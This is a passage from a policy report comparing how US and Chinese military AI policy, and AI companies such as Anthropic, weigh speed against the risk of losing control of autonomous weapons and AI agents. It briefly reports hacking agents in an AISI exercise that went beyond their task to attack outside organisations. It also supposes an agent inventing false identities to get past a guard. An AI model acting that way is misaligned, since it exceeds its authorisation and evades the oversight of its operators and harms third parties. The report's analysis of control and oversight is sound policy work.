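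| Characteristic | Meaning | A weapon outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | A drone that finds targets for other weapons to hit |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in its task | A swarm that an officer redirects once during its attack |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | A swarm that chooses and kills its own targets but obeys a recall signal |
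| Indiscriminate killing | It kills regardless of conditions and targets | A missile that nobody can recall but that attacks only warships |
| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | A robot that shoots everyone it meets and can't be stopped, but never learns |

Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five features, so China would lose almost nothing by giving such weapons up. China proposed the same five in 2018, according to *China's position on autonomous weapons*, so the definition isn't a recent response to better AI.

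In the 2022 paper, other systems are "acceptable" if they are always under human control, obey the laws of war and can be suspended by people at any time. These systems may still be highly autonomous, and each country would decide how to regulate them. The robot in the last row fits neither category because it never learns but nobody can suspend it. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) interprets the Chinese position as closer to having a human on the loop than to requiring approval of each attack, which is similar to the position of *PLA Daily*'s writers.

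Suspending a weapon at any time requires a working communications link, which an enemy will try to jam. The Chinese paper says autonomy is meant to make weapons less dependent on people and outside resources, and better able to survive. A drone that keeps fighting after it loses contact serves that purpose, but nobody can call it off while the jamming lasts. If it also starts attacking the wrong targets, its operators have lost control of it in the ordinary sense, even though the drone had a recall signal and China's definition would have allowed it.

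China says it would support a binding treaty when conditions are "ripe", meaning after countries agree on definitions and scope. In November 2025, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution calling for progress toward an agreement on autonomous weapons. The vote was 156 in favor and 5 against, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The Lieber Institute reports that China abstained, while the United States and Russia voted against. Later that month, in its *Working paper* (2025), China called the conventional weapons treaty the most appropriate forum for these talks and stressed consensus. Under that treaty's consensus rule, any member can block a decision.

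A year later, a review conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 member countries will keep talking until 2028. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The lack of a mandate leaves China free to develop autonomous weapons, and it is still unclear whether China would sign a treaty that required it to give something up.

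### Different rules for different ranks

The evidence fits both fear of machines and distrust of people, but at different levels of command. PLA writers and diplomats would accept considerable independence for weapons at the front, provided that someone can step in. Distrust of people matters more in planning and directing operations, where the PLA wants AI because it thinks many of the officers who do this work are not good enough. At the top, the PLA refuses to let a machine command at all.

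That refusal is weaker evidence of a fear of AI than it seems. The rule that the Party commands the gun is much older than military AI and was originally meant to restrain human generals. It would exclude even a perfectly obedient AI commander. The PLA also hasn't visibly given up any useful weapon in order to keep control of it, which would be stronger evidence that it worries about losing control.

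AI could also influence China's top leaders without any formal authority. Some of the requests Probasco and colleagues studied were for software that would analyze news, social media and business data to predict unrest and political tensions, and help set military objectives. Such software gives no orders, so it doesn't break the Party's rule. But Bresnick's experts feared that people would rely too heavily on AI, and PLA writers have warned of "information cocoons", in which users overlook whatever the system doesn't show them. Most of the experienced generals are gone, so Xi has fewer people who could tell him the software was wrong.

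## What risk of losing control does US defense policy accept?

Unlike the PLA, the Pentagon has published a detailed policy on autonomous weapons. The policy gives no figure for accepted risk and instead has senior officials judge each weapon. It also seems not to cover much of the frontier AI that the Pentagon now buys.

### Directive 3000.09

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, although some news reports have claimed that it does. Ashton Carter, then the deputy defense secretary, issued the policy in 2012 as Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

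The Congressional Research Service describes judgment in this sense as human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, including whether its use would be lawful. This doesn't require a person to approve each target. An officer who sends a drone to attack tanks in one valley for one hour could be exercising appropriate judgment even if the drone chooses which tanks to attack.

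The word "appropriate" is vague on purpose. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites a 2016 statement by US diplomats at the United Nations that the right level of judgment changes with the circumstances.

The directive deals with jamming better than China's proposal at the United Nations, which relies on people being able to suspend a weapon at any time. A US weapon must finish its attack within a period and an area that fit its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. The time and area limits don't need a radio link, so they could still work after an enemy had cut the drone off. But they depend on the drone's own software, so they offer little protection if that software malfunctions.

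Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. At the second review, the officials must verify that operators have clear procedures for deactivating the weapon, that someone is monitoring for changes that could make it fail, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended.

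The table applies the directive to some invented examples.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a ship an officer has chosen | No | A person selected the target |
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under the crew's supervision | No | It defends people and fires only at objects |
| A drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself | Yes, twice | It selects its own targets |
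| A drone that can attack with or without a person's approval | Yes, twice | One of its modes is autonomous |
| An AI agent that hacks enemy networks | No | The directive excludes cyber capabilities |
| An AI agent that plans a bombing campaign | Apparently not | The agent isn't itself a weapon |

The directive comes closest to stating an accepted risk in its glossary, which defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than getting the lowest possible risk by "never engaging targets". This is reasonable, since an army that refused all risk of hitting the wrong thing could never fire. But the directive doesn't define an acceptable level. It makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but doesn't set any. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior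 reviews if there is an "urgent military need".

Outsiders can't easily tell whether officials follow the directive. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 congressional report that found no weapon known to have gone through senior review since 2012. When civil society groups asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official refused to comment on individual weapons. Perhaps the armed services avoided designs that would need a review, in which case the rule did constrain them, or perhaps the reviews were secret.

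Anduril's Altius drones may be an example of giving up an advantage. Just Security describes them as able to carry out a whole mission by themselves, but an operator still decides whether to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. This limit might reflect caution about machines in general or only doubts about these drones, since militaries often impose such limits when the technology isn't good enough yet.

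Congress now gets more information than the public. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress must receive annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and a newer requirement is that it be notified of any waiver under the directive.

### Agents that aren't weapons

The directive's exclusions matter more now that AI agents can do so much without being part of a weapon. In July 2026, hacking agents attacked real organisations during AISI's exercise. A military version of those agents would be a cyber capability, which the directive excludes.

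The defense contractor Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for AI agents that plan, test and carry out multi-step actions. Just Security finds it unclear where such agents fit into the Pentagon's definitions. For example, an agent could choose 50 targets, rank them and match each to a missile. If an officer then approved the list, every missile would count as semi-autonomous, because a person had formally selected its target. No senior official would have to review the agent's part in choosing the targets.

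Agent Network, one of seven priority projects in the Department of War's January 2026 strategy, is to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers could have shared the work, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target. But it suggests how little time there may be for human judgment once software can propose targets that fast.

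Early in the war, US forces also mistakenly struck a girls' school, reportedly because outdated data labeled it a military facility. The strike shows that a person who approves an attack is limited by the information available, however careful they are. It was not a loss of control, since no machine acted against orders.

A Defense Department official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require one, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no operator once somebody has switched it on. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already corrected the same mistake about the 2012 version. The official may have been describing normal practice, which could be stricter than the rule but is easier to abandon because nobody has to publish the change.

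### NSM-25 and the REAIM conferences

In October 2024, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which set rules for how national security agencies should use AI. Its full title includes "Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence" (AGORA, *National Security Memorandum on AI*). Frontier models went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian body, for testing only if their developers agreed, and the administration also pressed for shared international norms (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). Vinh Nguyen was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer.

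One attempt at such norms was the State Department's November 2023 declaration on the responsible military use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, 58 states had endorsed it a year later. The Netherlands and South Korea started another, a series of conferences on responsible military AI called REAIM. The United States and China endorsed the call to action at the first conference, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. Neither country signed the declaration at the February 2026 conference in Spain.

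None of these texts is binding, so signing one is only weak evidence that a government worries about losing control. A refusal is slightly more informative, because it suggests that a government dislikes even a promise that would barely constrain it. China may have refused for another reason, since it prefers to discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations. The United States refused after a change of president and a few weeks after the Pentagon told its staff to hurry.

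### "Speed wins"

Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 9, 2026 comes closer than any other Pentagon document to comparing the danger of AI with the danger of delay. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he tells the Department of War to treat "the risks of not moving fast enough" as greater than those of "imperfect alignment".

It isn't clear what Hegseth means by "alignment". He may be using the word in its technical sense, about the aims and behavior of AI systems. But in government offices, it often means getting everyone to agree before acting. The memo elsewhere uses "aligned" and "aligns" in this sense, about plans and policies that fit together, and the sentence comes in a passage about measuring how fast the department works. So it might only mean that offices shouldn't wait for one another. He could also mean political alignment, since the memo bans models with ideological "tuning".

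The technical meaning is still the most likely, because the sentence is about risks, it appears in a strategy for adopting frontier models, and "imperfect alignment" is a natural way to describe those models. But a single ambiguous phrase is weak evidence that the Pentagon has consciously accepted a risk of losing control.

If the technical reading is right, the sentence means, in the model of accepted risk, that C, the loss from holding back, is greater than p × L, the chance of losing control multiplied by the loss it would cause. If L is 200, C must be above 2 when p is 1% and above 40 when p is 20%. Hegseth could well be right about a chatbot that summarizes documents and wrong about a later agent with access to weapons. The memo doesn't distinguish between such systems or set a level of risk above which speed should no longer come first.

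The military's target of fielding new models within 30 days of their public release makes this more serious. To meet it, the military would have about a month to find out how a model behaves on military networks and with military tools. The developer will have tested the model before release, but probably not with access to classified military systems. In AISI's exercise, staff mistakenly relied on a judgment they had made about weaker models. A military that replaces its models every few months will have many chances to repeat that mistake.

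Hegseth's instruction on testing is also ambiguous. He calls for a "Wartime Approach to Blockers" and tells the department to eliminate blockers to data sharing, security authorizations, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". This could mean removing whatever delays testing, as with data sharing, or it could mean that testing is itself a blocker, like the "other policies" at the end of the list. An official who wants to skip a test could cite the second reading.

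That official could also take the matter to a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which the under secretary for research and engineering was to set up with the power to waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not a statute, so its reviews seem to fall within the board's power, even though the directive gives the right to waive them to the deputy secretary. The same under secretary is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before its formal development, and will therefore have to decide whether a review is a safeguard to keep or a barrier to remove.

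The measurements in Hegseth's memo also favor speed. Program leaders must report how quickly they deploy AI, and future funding will depend mainly on how much people use it and how much it affects their missions. The memo doesn't require leaders to report how often a system does something its operators didn't want.

### NSPM-11

President Trump replaced NSM-25 on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to give their staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay" and to ensure that all AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Its definitions are precise enough to apply to the agents in AISI's exercise.

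| Property | Definition in the memorandum | AISI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs "as required, without failure, under given conditions" | Unclear, because an agent can succeed at its task while also attacking outsiders |
| Robustness | It keeps up a level of performance, even outside the conditions it was meant for | Probably passed, since the agents kept working on the open internet |
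| Steerability | People can "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives | Failed in the 10 runs where agents went beyond the exercise |
| Controllability | People can "monitor the operation and outcomes" and correct the system when necessary | Partly failed, since staff could stop the agents but took three days to notice |

Steerability is close to alignment, and controllability is almost the opposite of loss of control. So a US president has ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to keep technical control of their AI, which is more than Chinese law requires of anyone. The other two properties are ordinary requirements for equipment, and one of them, robustness, could even make a misbehaving agent harder to stop.

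To protect sovereign control, the memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on, disable it, degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Most commentators connect this termination clause to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. But because the four properties are among those policies, an agency could also use the clause against a vendor that kept selling it models nobody could control.

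An army has good reason not to let a supplier switch off its software during a battle. But without that power, a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in its model would have to persuade officials to shut down the military's copies, and those officials may be depending on the model at the time.

The memorandum's definition of AI incident response is too narrow. It covers degraded performance and lost or leaked data, including malfunctions and attacks by adversaries. If an agent did its work well but invented false identities to get past a guard, that might not count as an incident.

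Agencies must "prioritize" research on the four properties. The memorandum sets no budget or deadline for this research, although it sets 120-day deadlines for drawing up standard test methods and for speeding up the purchase of new models. It also calls for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for its director of operational test and evaluation, whose office judges whether new weapons work safely under realistic conditions. The administration could in theory pay for AI testing elsewhere, but a proposed cut of that size is better evidence of its priorities than the memorandum's wording.

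### How to read the memorandum

Nguyen thinks the memorandum makes speed and safeguards "joint requirements rather than a trade-off". The US government depends on models it didn't build and couldn't replicate, so he thinks it must buy them quickly while developing its own means to check them. He takes "controllable" to mean that operators can cut a system off as soon as it goes wrong, which is stricter than the memorandum's wording. He also admits that a standard's value depends on how well it can be verified.

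That admission is important because the means of verification are mostly still plans. An agency can have both speed and safety if good tests take a week, but it has to choose if they take three months and the model is due in 30 days. Hegseth's strategy calls for choosing speed. The president's memorandum outranks that strategy and orders the department to bring its policies into line. But the memorandum also demands frontier models without delay, so the department could keep its 30-day target and claim to have complied.

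Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who wrote about autocrats' reasons for wanting AI weapons, sees "more continuity than change". The memorandum makes commanders responsible for how their units use AI, which Horowitz says experts from both parties have wanted for years. He ran the Pentagon office in charge of Directive 3000.09 under Biden, so he knows the policy well and has some stake in concluding that it survives. He worries about whether anyone will trust this administration to carry out the rules it has written.

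Holding a commander responsible for a system doesn't ensure that anyone can control it, though. A commander who knows that a disaster would end their career has a reason to be careful about what they deploy, but if they misjudge a system, punishing them won't restore control of it.

EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum removes guardrails and accuses its drafters of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from careful governance to adoption. But Giovanni Rocco of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, welcomed the memorandum in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*.

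These people are partly talking about different dangers. EPIC, a privacy group, mainly objects to what the government will do with AI that obeys it. On loss of control in the narrow sense, Horowitz's reading fits the text better, because the order to keep AI steerable and controllable is a stronger statement than anything in Hegseth's strategy. But the officials who have to carry out that order are now clearly under more pressure to move fast.

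### The revision of Directive 3000.09

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline or what a new version would change. By law, the defense secretary must notify Congress's defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, so committee members may know more than the public.

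Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the order. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he doubted whether anyone had properly analyzed the risks of such a fast revision. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews could lead US weapons to kill American troops or foreign civilians. He also argued that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident, so that the country where it happened would restrict or expel US forces.

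This is a good argument to use on generals because it makes safety a military advantage. Even an army that cares only about winning should want to avoid weapons that an enemy can exploit to cause a diplomatic disaster. The argument would be less effective against an AI system that caused trouble without an enemy's help.

Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not as concerned about the revision, because he trusts the military to prioritize reliability. He is probably right about weapons that miss their targets, since soldiers don't want them. His confidence is less convincing for AI agents that do what they are asked but also do things they weren't asked to do, because such agents can look reliable for a long time.

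On June 10, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill that would write the directive's review process into law. According to Liang, the bill would also require autonomous weapons and military AI to have human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, a fail-safe for taking manual control, and records of how the system selected targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The bill would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. NOTUS reports that it would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgment. That rule would cover some of the agents that the directive leaves out.

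Putting the reviews into law would also protect them from the Barrier Removal Board, which can't waive statutes. However, the same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and the House committee's version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon. In the summer of 2026, Liang considered it uncertain whether the Senate provisions would win final passage.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

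On September 30, Hegseth announced a new military command for drones and robots. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command will have some of the powers of an armed service and will both buy and use weapons. Hegseth took the idea from Ukraine, and he thinks the lesson there is to have a system that adapts quickly rather than to find one winning type of drone. The Army, Navy and other services will each set up a component of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

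Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a November 30 memo that sets a tight schedule. The Pentagon is to nominate a commander by January 7, 2027 and have the command ready for its first operations by October 1. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act. The memo describes the command's mission as building cheap unmanned weapons rapidly and in large numbers, and winning "the cost exchange", which means destroying things that are more expensive than the weapons used. The mission description doesn't mention testing or human judgment.

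This attitude to risk may be sensible for cheap drones. A malfunctioning drone can kill people, but it runs out of fuel or battery and can't copy itself. The danger grows if the command takes the same attitude to the AI agents that direct the drones, because a fault in one agent could affect a whole fleet.

The command's methods will also conflict with Directive 3000.09 as it stood in 2023. Hegseth wants soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs to change their weapons in rapid cycles. The directive requires a new senior review of an autonomous weapon, before development and again before fielding, whenever its algorithms, targets or surroundings change enough to fall outside the last approval. Three senior Pentagon officials conduct each review, and they are too busy to do one every few weeks for every drone. They could ask the deputy secretary for waivers, approve whole families of weapons in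 advance, or decide that most changes are too small to need review. Any of these would let the command raise the accepted risk without changing the directive.

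## When the US government and AI companies disagreed about limits, who was more cautious?

In 2026 the US government and AI companies disagreed publicly about what the armed forces may do with a company's models and how fast companies should build more capable ones. These disputes are better evidence of how much risk each side accepts than policy documents are, because the companies and officials involved had something to lose.

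### The contract

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out a largely uncontested history of Anthropic's dispute with the US government. US intelligence and defense agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms were fairly loose for military users, who could have Claude analyze foreign intelligence and even help attack enemy computers, but could not use it for "mass surveillance of Americans" or "lethal autonomous warfare".

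These two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. For three months its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth also put Michael's office in charge of removing barriers to military AI.

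Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. An Anthropic executive said, and the government does not dispute, that Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". Hegseth also gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that these threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats its product as essential.

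Anthropic refused on February 26. Trump ordered federal agencies to drop the company the next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

Two other suppliers, OpenAI and xAI, had accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In a staff memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He apologized for the memo the following week.

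Negotiations still continued. On March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice that it was a security risk, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." In April, the company briefed officials on a powerful new model, Mythos, which it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. News outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency was using it.

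### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, according to its brief to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Anthropic, 2026). The first law concerns military systems and lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier if an adversary might sabotage them. The second is a 2018 act on the security of the government's supply chains.

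Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case under the first law in California, temporarily blocked the government's ban in March. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic, finding that officials had illegally punished it for criticizing them. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude during a war. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued instead that it could not trust the company. Lin thought the emails and the interest in Mythos were inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur".

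Michael responded that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. He could say this because Lin's ruling did not cover the designation under the 2018 act.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one, leaving that designation in place. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit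 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending in late November.

### The case for elected authority

The government's main argument is that it, rather than the companies, should set the limits. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, so a democracy has good reason not to let its suppliers set limits on its army. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by Common Dreams, said the department would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over those decisions.

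Michael later gave the court the example of a December 2025 meeting in which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. If his account is right, this was a bad arrangement, because a commander can't wait on the phone during a missile attack. But Anthropic was offering exceptions, and the contract would have been stricter without them. Anthropic maintains that operational decisions belong to the military and that its limits concerned only two broad areas of use.

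The Pentagon also argued that the limits were unnecessary because law and military policy already covered autonomous weapons and surveillance. Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons but doesn't prohibit them, so Anthropic's limit was stricter. Amodei replied that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a capable model could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

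If elected officials should have the last word, that justifies ending Anthropic's contract, but not punishing the company for declining to sell by barring the military's other contractors from dealing with it. Lin accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

In the assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz, Nguyen finds that the president's June memorandum settles who controls a model in use, but not whether the company, the president, the courts or Congress decides what the model may lawfully do. Nguyen would leave that decision to Congress. Because Congress is elected, this would answer the objection that nobody elected Amodei, and it would also stop the Pentagon from changing the limits by itself.

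None of this settles who was more cautious, because a government can have the right to make a decision and still choose the riskier option.

### Reliability and loss of control

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. The surveillance limit was mainly about values. Amodei called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", and the danger he described comes from AI that does exactly what officials want. A model that compiled files on every American for officials would still be fully under their control. His only argument about reliability in surveillance was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

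The weapons limit was mostly about reliability. Amodei thinks fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defense one day, but he thinks today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to run them. He offered to work with the department on research to make the models more reliable, and says it didn't accept.

A weapon can be unreliable without being out of control, like a drone that mistakes a bus for a tank but still obeys an order to return. Requiring human approval gives some protection against both problems, because a person can reject a bad target and the machine has less room to act by itself. So the weapons limit counts as evidence that Anthropic worried about loss of control, though the company's stated concern was broader.

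The limit also left out much of the danger of losing control of AI. Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude in offensive cyber operations, the kind of work in which AISI's agents went beyond their exercise. An agent that breaks into computers can do more to escape its operators than a drone can. Anthropic sensibly limited uses where a mistake would kill someone, but those aren't the uses in which an AI system is most likely to escape.

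The government's side also raised unpredictability. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This concern doesn't explain the Pentagon's actions well, though it is a respectable argument for being careful with AI. Every frontier model is a black box, and the Pentagon replaced one with others. An official who mainly feared unpredictable models would have restricted all of them, or at least welcomed a vendor's warning that its own model wasn't ready.

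Still, the Pentagon paid some attention to how its models behaved. Before the department deployed a new version of Claude, it and outside cloud companies tested the model without Anthropic's supervision. Neither side has published the results, so outsiders can't judge whether the tests would have caught an agent that goes beyond its orders.

Anthropic put revenue at risk to keep its position. It told the D.C. Circuit that customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions. The Pentagon gave up a supplier it valued, but it did so to get rid of a limit. On autonomous weapons, the part of the dispute closest to loss of control, Anthropic was clearly more cautious than the Pentagon.

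### The autumn slowdown

The second disagreement was about speed. In September 2026, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and announced a precautionary slowdown. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that he also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scaled back his company's development the same month and wrote, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness."

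Trump disagreed, playing down the need to slow AI development and telling reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins". In the model of accepted risk, he was saying that C, the loss from letting a rival go first, matters more than anything else. Altman was saying that a company shouldn't take certain risks, however large C is. Amodei's position is in between, because he fears both a Chinese lead and an American accident.

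*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei gave details of the slowdown in a second essay on November 30. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his reasons. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

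Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay, because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and about an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over a Chinese one. In the same essay, Amodei said that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and that it would wait 14 days before using each new model for research on making AI more capable.

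Giving up an advantage is the strongest kind of evidence, and the company did so here partly because it was worried about alignment. Neither the US nor the Chinese government is known to have done anything comparable with a model it wanted. But those governments don't train frontier models on this scale, so they haven't faced the same decision. Security was also one of the main reasons for the delay, and any company would want to protect its most valuable product from theft.

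The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the essay is a step in the right direction but does not go far enough. The group modeled Anthropic's training delay of 42 days or more and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect may be this small because Anthropic continues its smaller experiments and its competitors continue everything. A company that holds back alone can therefore lose a large part of its lead while giving the rest of the world hardly any extra time.

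Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, much longer than America's lead over China. The group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, the group would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

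This fear of a rival, which leads states to accept more risk, can affect companies too. In the first model, C is small for companies because they have only a market to lose. Amodei talks as though Anthropic would also suffer from a Chinese victory, and a chief executive who believes that may accept much more risk than an ordinary businessman would.

### What companies promised and what they did

Anthropic's slowdown is more impressive than the rest of its record. In February 2026, the same month it refused the Pentagon, it dropped its promises to pause in certain circumstances even if its rivals kept going. A company that will stop only when others do is in the same position as the two states in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

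On November 18, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organizers also cited the abandoned commitments. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, by the organizers' count. They included both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably don't all want the same thing from Anthropic. Amodei published his second essay 12 days after the statement, when the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The delay was real, but he had reason to want Anthropic to look responsible.

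Some of Anthropic's researchers have been more worried than its management. ABC News reports that one resigned in September over what he considered reckless risks. Another, a senior safety researcher who stayed, put the chance that AI would "kill all humans" within a decade at 10%. That is one employee's estimate, not the company's, and it covers AI from every developer. But someone who shared it and attributed much of the risk to Anthropic's work would conclude that the company accepts more danger than the state with no feared rival, whose limit is 5.7%.

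Companies also differ a great deal from one another. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight of them in the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*:

| Grade | Companies |
|---|---|
| C+ | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| C | Google DeepMind |
| D | xAI, Meta, Z.ai (China), DeepSeek (China) |
| D− | Alibaba (China) |

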